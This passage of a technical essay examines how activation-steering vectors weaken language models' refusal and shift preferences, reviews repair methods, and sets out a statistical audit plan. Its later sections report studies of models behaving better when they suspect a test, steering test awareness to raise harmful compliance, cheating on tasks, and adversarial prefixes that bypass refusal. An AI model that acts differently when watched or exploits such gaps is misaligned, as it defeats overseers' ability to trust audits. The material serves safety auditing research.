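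The improvement beyond the unsteered rate is harder to explain. If a vector had a simple linear effect on refusal, adding it and subtracting it would have opposite effects. The original vectors for Qwen2.5 7B roughly fit this pattern, raising average attack success by 10.5 points when added and lowering it by about 8 when subtracted. The corrected vectors lowered it in both cases, by about 9 points when added and about 15 when subtracted, so the correction must do more than cancel a harmful effect on refusal.

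The correction may make the model refuse requests because of their adversarial wording rather than their harm. In training, adversarial wording appeared only with harmful requests, and the false-refusal tests used harmless requests in ordinary wording. Testing the corrected model on harmless requests in adversarial wording would show whether it responds to the harm or the wording. The correction's success against three new kinds of attack is some evidence against this explanation, but those attacks may share features with the ones in training.

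The correction didn't restore mathematical accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B solves 81.9% of GSM8K problems without steering. Adding the original vectors lowered that by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and adding the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. Since refusal recovered almost completely, the two side effects must depend on at least partly different features of the vector, which supports the view that competence and refusal are separable.

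### Steering only when it is needed

Another approach leaves the vector alone and restricts when it acts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a vector only if the prompt's hidden state resembles a second vector, c, which represents a category of request:

h′ = h + f × αv

The switch f is 1 if the similarity between h and its projection onto c is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Once the condition is met, the vector stays on for the rest of the reply. Lee and colleagues built the method to make a model refuse harmful requests without refusing everything else. A developer could use the same switch to apply a mathematics vector only to mathematics problems, so that it doesn't affect how the model responds to an ordinary request for a scam email.

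The weak point of conditional steering is the switch, which is meant to turn steering on only for certain prompts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaSteer* that all three models they tested scored 0% on both mathematics benchmarks when steered by a refusal vector with such a switch. They attribute this to the switch misclassifying mathematics problems as malicious requests. A score of exactly zero suggests bad tuning more than a limit of the approach, but it shows how badly a switch can fail on a kind of prompt that its examples didn't cover. Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering and still found side effects, notably in Llama 3.1 8B.

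Sheng and colleagues replace the switch with a matrix, Δ, that computes a different edit for each hidden state:

h′ = h + λΔh

They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector for malicious ones. They collect hidden states from harmless prompts, find the null space (the directions in which those states have no component), and make Δ respond only to those directions. If all harmless states in a toy model have the form (x, 0), Δ can respond only to the second coordinate, so a harmless state gets no edit and a malicious state such as (1, 3) can get a large one. Real hidden states vary a little in almost every direction, so the method treats the directions with the least variation as if they had none.

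| Model | Attacks resisted, before → after | GSM8K, before → after | GSM8K with a plain refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 91.9% | 81% → 84% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% → 97.3% | 96% → 95% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% → 98.2% | 79% → 79% | 0% |

This is an impressive way to add refusal, but it doesn't remove another vector's side effects. Combining the two could even make the model refuse harmless problems. If a mathematics vector v has already shifted a harmless hidden state from h to h + v, the matrix Δ computes Δh + Δv. The first term is near zero, but the second may not be. Developers could avoid this by collecting the harmless states with the mathematics vector switched on. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on large reasoning models.

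### Changing how the vector is made

A developer can also include refusals of harmful requests in the examples used to produce the vector. *Steering Externalities* tried this for its compliance vector in Llama 3 8B, extracting a direction from 50 everyday instructions paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. With the new vector, the model fulfilled 5% of harmful requests, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering. Under the CoP attack, it fulfilled 76%, compared with 93% with the original vector and 73% without steering.

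However, the safer vector also prevented fewer refusals, one in 100 harmless requests compared with the original's two. A difference of one request is too small to show whether the researchers removed the harm or just made the vector weaker.

A more general approach is to limit how much steering changes the model's output. The filter that Siu and colleagues used to discard settings that disrupt everyday instructions is a simple example. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) describes a stronger version that trains the model's weights so that steering barely changes its output on ordinary questions. Steering still has a strong effect on adversarial prompts because they are unlike the training questions. That is useful if the vector is meant to strengthen refusal. With a mathematics vector, however, the training would not protect refusal on adversarial prompts, where it is weakest, unless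 it also included harmful requests. The limit would also have to exempt mathematics problems, where the developer wants the output to change.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that removes a vector's most erratic part. The method finds directions in which a tiny change to the vector has a large and unpredictable effect on the first word of the reply, then subtracts the vector's component along the 15 most extreme ones. These components hold 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cosine between the old and new vectors is at least 0.97. Steering along these directions alone made the wrong first word more likely than the right one for 53% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. After the subtraction, the vectors did better than the originals in all 25 tests of longer replies. Azizi and colleagues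 mainly study whether vectors achieve their intended effect, so it remains open whether the method also reduces side effects. It takes about 40 seconds per layer, so it would be easy to try on a reasoning vector.

### When the repair holds only for plain requests

Goyal and Daumé give the main reason to distrust repairs that pass ordinary safety tests. They distinguish three things that steering should preserve: general abilities, closely related behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and that same behaviour when prompts are worded adversarially.

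Researchers used five methods to reduce needless refusals in four models. To protect safety, they included harmful requests paired with refusals in the training examples. One of the methods, partial orthogonalization, also removes the part of the needless-refusal direction that overlaps with the direction for justified refusals. They chose steering strengths that increased compliance with harmless requests but not with harmful ones. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests, both plain and with 25 adversarial prefixes. The table gives the share of safe replies and the range of changes across the five methods.

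| Model | Plain, unsteered | Change, points | Adversarial, unsteered | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Safety under adversarial wording fell in all 20 combinations. In Gemma, every method made the model slightly safer on plain requests but clearly less safe on adversarial ones. Partial orthogonalization did no better than average in Llama 3.1 8B, where it lowered safety by 25 points.

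Goyal and Daumé suggest that adversarial prefixes move the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. A vector that increases compliance with harmless requests would then also increase compliance with the disguised harmful ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one layer in Qwen, which leaves out most of what the hidden states contain. If the explanation is right, conditional steering and null-space methods have the same weakness, because they also rely on hidden states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

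The problem also occurs outside refusal. In a second experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. The models still answered correctly from memory when given no text, but irrelevant or misleading passages caused errors more often.

Li and Kasneci probably got better results for two reasons. First, they included adversarial wording in training, whereas Goyal and Daumé protected refusal only on plain requests. Goyal and Daumé warned that tuning on known attacks might not help against new ones, but Li and Kasneci's correction helped against three new attacks. Second, Li and Kasneci had an easier task. A vector for self-awareness or short answers can work without reducing refusal, but a vector against needless refusals can't, so its benefit is much harder to separate from its harm.

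A reasoning vector is probably more like the vector for short answers, and for such vectors the loss of refusal looks largely avoidable. This counts against the strong version of the shared-machinery view, which holds that the benefit can't come without the harm. The evidence is still consistent with the weaker version, because the standard methods produced vectors that damaged safety, and finding better ones took a search aimed at refusal.

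### Why restored refusal says little about preferences

All these repairs aim to preserve either refusal or the model's output on ordinary prompts. Constrained ablation measures refusal only over the first four tokens of a reply, so it can't show whether a model has recovered its concern about harm or only the habit of saying "I cannot".

The simplified rule for refusal shows how a repair could hide value drift. In the earlier example, halving the weight on harm led the model to write the scam email and to take a gain for the user at a stranger's expense. Lowering the refusal threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would make the model refuse the email again, because the email still scores 0.3, and the attack success rate would return to normal. But the model would still prefer to take the gain at the stranger's expense.

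Li and Kasneci's corrected power-seeking vector changed the model's disposition, as intended, but left its refusal behavior almost unchanged. On multiple-choice questions, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B gave the power-seeking answers a probability of 32%. The original vector raised this to 72% and the corrected one to 71%. With the corrected vector, the average attack success rate was within a point of the unsteered model's, so a developer who tested only refusal would have seen almost no change.

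Constrained ablation could account for preferences with a third limit on how much the vector may change the model's choices between pairs of outcomes. Training a mathematics vector under this limit would directly test the shared-machinery view. If training found a vector that kept the gain in mathematics without changing the choices, mathematical ability and preferences would be separable in that model. If every vector that met the limit lost the gain, that would suggest the two are linked, though training might have missed a better vector.

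## How to audit an intervention for value drift

A repaired vector can restore refusal and still leave a model's preferences changed, so it needs the same tests as the original. Testers should treat the edited model as new, because safety results for the unedited one may no longer hold. Companies have already considered steering the models they sell. In mid-2026, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would steer Claude Fable 5 without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of rival frontier models. It reversed this decision within 48 hours, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. An outside tester who had examined the ordinary model would have learned little about the steered version.

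### Steady scores and large changes in refusal

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo et al., 2026) shows how much a developer can miss by testing only competence and the intended effect. Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. In preventative steering, developers add such a vector to the hidden states while they fine-tune a model on data that shows the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning shifts the weights less toward it. The developers remove the vector before deployment, so any lasting effects are in the weights. The study is therefore better evidence about how to audit an edit than about what a vector does during inference.

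Other researchers had recommended the method because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data showing either hallucination or sycophancy, applying the vector at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. For each model and type of data, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across these strengths, and the answers stayed coherent. The table shows attack success on HarmBench without the vector and at full strength.

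| Model | Hallucination vector | Hallucination score at full strength | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector lowered attack success by 39 to 85 points but left most of the hallucination. Most of that drop came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96% for hallucination. The vector therefore changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination, the trait it targeted.

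The vector may have produced this welcome side effect mostly by preventing fine-tuning from damaging refusal. Without the vector, Llama fulfilled 61% of harmful requests after training on the hallucination data and 8% after training on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data had probably damaged refusal. Tang and colleagues measured attack success only in fine-tuned models, so a developer can't tell whether the steered ones are safer than the original chat models.

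With the sycophancy vector, the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results, so a team that ran only one would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it chose. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench score did not change, the score on a third benchmark, StrongREJECT, fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

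Some of the conflict may be noise, since each figure comes from a single training run. The exact HarmBench percentages all match counts out of 159, the number of requests that Arditi and colleagues used. If this test also used 159, Llama's rise is from 13 requests to 19. The 17-point rise on XSTest is harder to explain by the choice of prompts, though another training run might not reproduce it.

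### Setting the limits in advance

Before testing, the team should write down the smallest gain that would justify the edit and the most drift it will accept. For example, it might require a gain of at least 5 points on mathematics and allow at most 3 more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests. If the team sets these limits after testing, it can nearly always find some layer and strength that looks acceptable.

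Raj's study of how far a model can be steered within a fixed loss of competence used a good order of steps for an audit. Raj chose the layer using only data on the target behaviour, chose the strength using the competence tests, and then froze both. If a setting failed on new questions, Raj counted it as a failure and didn't look for a replacement. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) similarly chooses the strength on separate data and keeps it fixed through every stress test.

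With the settings frozen, 15 interventions failed the final check at the 3-point limit, although all of them would have passed on the selection data alone. Seven of them no longer clearly shifted the behaviour, and 11 exceeded the limit on at least one competence test, with 3 failing on both counts.

The limits also protect only what the team measures. The steered models lost an average of 10 points on GSM8K, and their perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by an average of 6.6%, and by more at higher strengths. The test that came closest to its limit varied by model. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three, so a team that limited losses on only one of these tests would have accepted worse settings in some models.

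The same rule works for values if the team sets a separate limit for each one:

upper confidence bound on the increase in harm ≤ limit, for every value tested

An edit passes the audit only if the upper confidence bound on the increase in harmful compliance is below a set limit. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which a team can achieve by testing too few prompts. Suppose the original and edited models both fulfil 2% of harmful requests, and the limit is 3 percentage points. With 100 separate prompts per model, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is about 3.3 points, so even a harmless edit would fail. With 585 prompts per model, the bound is about 1.3 points and the edit passes.

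### Strengths, random vectors and prompts

Testing only the planned strength can mislead. In Tang and colleagues' sweep of the hallucination vector, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at 3. The team should test strengths from zero to somewhat beyond the planned one, count garbled answers separately, and then confirm the chosen strength on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

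At that strength, the team should repeat the edit with random vectors of equal length. The chance of seeing such a large effect if the learned vector were just another random one is

p = (1 + number of random vectors with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random vectors)

With 20 random vectors, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 4.8%. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) first drew 100 directions of each of three kinds, but after correction for three comparisons the smallest possible p was still 3/101, about 3%. No vector could have met their 1% threshold, so they drew 320 of each kind instead.

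Even if a learned vector clearly outperforms random ones, this is only limited evidence that its exact direction matters, because random vectors are almost perpendicular to it. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy and adjusted every direction to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. Random directions had 26% of the learned vector's effect on average, while directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to it had 73%. The direction clearly mattered, but many fairly different directions would have had much of the same effect.

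A stricter control randomly swaps the positive and negative labels within the example pairs before rebuilding the vector. This keeps the examples and the method but scrambles the contrast that the vector is meant to capture. Raj's learned vectors beat the 97.5th percentile of random vectors of equal length in 105 of 109 settings, but beat the same percentile of label-swapped vectors in only 79. However, a label-swapped vector can still point in a similar direction to the original. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the label-swapped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, so a team that uses this control should also report the cosines.

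These controls help find the cause of drift but don't make it acceptable, because users face the same loss of refusal whether the vector's direction or its strength causes it. If random vectors weaken refusal as much as the mathematics vector does, the developer should probably try a lower strength before looking for a better direction.

The team should also look for a prompt that gives the same gain. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of steering, prompting and training in two Gemma 2 models. The models had to work a given concept into their answers, and the researchers averaged 11 kinds of side effect, including lost knowledge, weaker refusal and bias. No activation steering method in either model produced stronger concept expression than the best prompting method without also causing larger side effects. In the 2-billion-parameter model,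 the prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the relevance of answers by 0.11. A difference-in-means vector raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27.

If an instruction to check each step improves mathematics as much as editing the hidden states does, with less drift, there is little reason to make the edit. If the instruction causes as much drift as the edit, the cause may be the extra reasoning and not the edit. A trained reasoning vector may compare better with prompting than a vector that makes a model mention a concept, since mentioning a concept is very different from solving a mathematics problem. An equal-weighted average of the measures can hide a serious loss on one of them, such as refusal.

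### Testing the values themselves

Refusal tests should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that only sound dangerous, drawn from more than one benchmark. Some of the harmful requests need adversarial wording, because Goyal and Daumé found that models could become less safe on such requests even when they had become slightly safer on plain ones. The team should also test in other languages. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller Gemma model prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most of the 13 methods they compared expressed the concept about as well as in English, but 11 reduced the relevance of the answers more than they did in English.

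Multi-turn tests can catch drift that no single request would show. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversation, for example, the model encouraged a user's delusion. A long conversation also gives the edit more chances to affect the model's responses.

Tests of honesty should separate lying from ignorance, as MASK does, and include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They tested an anti-sycophancy vector on two models with two scoring methods. In all four cases, the vector improved the score with mistaken users, but in three it lowered the score with correct ones. The vector seems to have made the models contradict people, which a test with only mistaken users would have counted as a success.

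To test preferences, the team can give the model choices where skill makes no difference, show the options in both orders, and separately ask it to predict the outcome of each option. Arbitrary choices, such as a favourite colour, can serve as a control, as in *AntiPaSTO*.

An audit should collect at least some answers as free text. Steering kept Llama 3.1 from finishing an answer in 12 of 288 sets of matched responses, a failure that Raj's multiple-choice tests could not show.

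Scoring free text usually requires a judge model, and the team has to check the judge's scores against human ratings. Luo and colleagues required their judge to score at least 0.80 on a measure of agreement with human labels, but it scored 0.56. Checking the judge against a second judge model is not enough. In Ong and colleagues' study, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.93, even though the first judge had not met the standard for agreement with a human rater on most of the behaviours checked.

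### How many prompts the tests need

Suppose the unedited model fulfils 2% of harmful requests and the team wants to notice a rise to 5%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, the number of prompts per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05, this gives 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 requests. A standard set of 100 requests would detect the rise about 20% of the time, and the 400 requests in HarmBench would detect it about 64% of the time.

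The formula applies when each model gets different prompts. Giving both models the same prompts requires fewer of them, because the team can count the prompts on which the outcome changed. If the edit turns 3.5% of the outcomes from refusal to compliance and 0.5% the other way, about 350 shared prompts are enough. Sampling five answers to each of 100 prompts gives less information than sampling one answer to each of 500, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

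Seeing no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate of harmful compliance is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 400 independent prompts is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.75%, so a team that sees no failures can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.75%, 100,000 similar requests would lead to about 750 harmful answers. A quick estimate of the upper limit after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of prompts, which gives 3% for a set of 100.

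An audit of many behaviours also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless edit has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Luo and colleagues used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This suits a short list of important values. For a broad scan of dozens of behaviours, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that Ong and colleagues used misses fewer real changes but allows some false alarms. Correction requires more data. To detect the rise from 2% to 5% at the strictest threshold for ten tests, the team needs about 990 prompts per model instead of 585.

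A team that approves an edit only if it passes the test for every limit doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. An edit that exceeds a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that limit's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But a harmless edit can easily fail at least one test. If it passes each of 20 independent tests 80% of the time, it passes all 20 only about 1% of the time. The team should therefore set firm limits for a few values, test those with many prompts, and use the rest of the audit to look for unexpected changes.

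### When the edit changes whether the model suspects a test

Even a large audit can go wrong if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. An edit to the hidden states could change that suspicion, and attack success would then rise or fall for a reason unrelated to values. Suppose that a model fulfils 2% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't:

| | Prompts it takes for a test | Complies if it suspects a test | Complies otherwise | Measured rate |
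|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 75% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Only suspicion changes | 25% | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Values and suspicion change | 100% | 4% | 20% | 4% |

In the second row, measured compliance doubles even though the model responds exactly as before in each situation. In the third row, the model has become twice as willing to help with harmful requests, but the audit shows no change.

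Developers' own reports suggest that this is a practical problem. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes tests in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, this sometimes made misaligned responses more common. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to report full results from a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explains that the model often said it was being tested, and that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations.

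*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that suppressing test awareness and related representations made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Test awareness may therefore confound audits of refusal more than audits of other values. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no information about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

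Researchers can deliberately steer a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026), researchers trained a model to write Python code differently during evaluations, then used a steering vector to make it act as if it were deployed. The effect on safety varies between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled the share of harmful tasks it carried out, while steering some other models towards awareness increased their share. It is unknown whether a mathematics vector has any such effect, but one built from benchmark problems might.

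*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested can make it suspect that it is. A simpler check is to tell both the edited and unedited models, in half of the prompts, that they are in a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one such line to a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The result is tentative and comes from one environment, but the design is easy to copy. If the line changes the edited model's behaviour much more or less than the unedited model's, the team can't attribute the whole difference between them to values. Prompts from ordinary use, with private details removed, are another useful comparison because they look less like a test.

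A team with the weights can also train a probe for test awareness, or suppress test awareness in both models and repeat the audit. The team needs to check the probe on the edited model, and suppression is a second edit that may have side effects. According to the news site gentic.news, a replication of Anthropic's method found that unrelated control vectors changed blackmail rates about as much as the test-awareness vectors did. Some models might also detect the edit. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that the best of several models fine-tuned to report steering vectors detected 95.5% of those for concepts it hadn't seen in training. This doesn't show that models without that fine-tuning can do the same.

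### Which steps need the weights

Anyone who can send prompts to both the edited and the unedited model can do most of the behavioural testing. Finding out why a behaviour changed usually requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to run the extra edits.

| Part of the audit | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Refusal, honesty and preferences, including adversarial and multi-turn tests | Answers from both models |
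| Comparison with a prompt | Answers from the unedited model |
| Telling the models that they are in a test | Answers from both models |
| Sweep of strengths | Weights, or a strength setting that the developer exposes |
| Random and label-swapped vectors | Weights |
| Probing or suppressing test awareness | Weights |
| Forecasting side effects before steering | Weights |

An outside tester can find that an edit weakened refusal without knowing whether the edit's direction or its size caused the change. The tester also needs the unedited model for comparison and must trust the developer that the two versions differ only in the edit.
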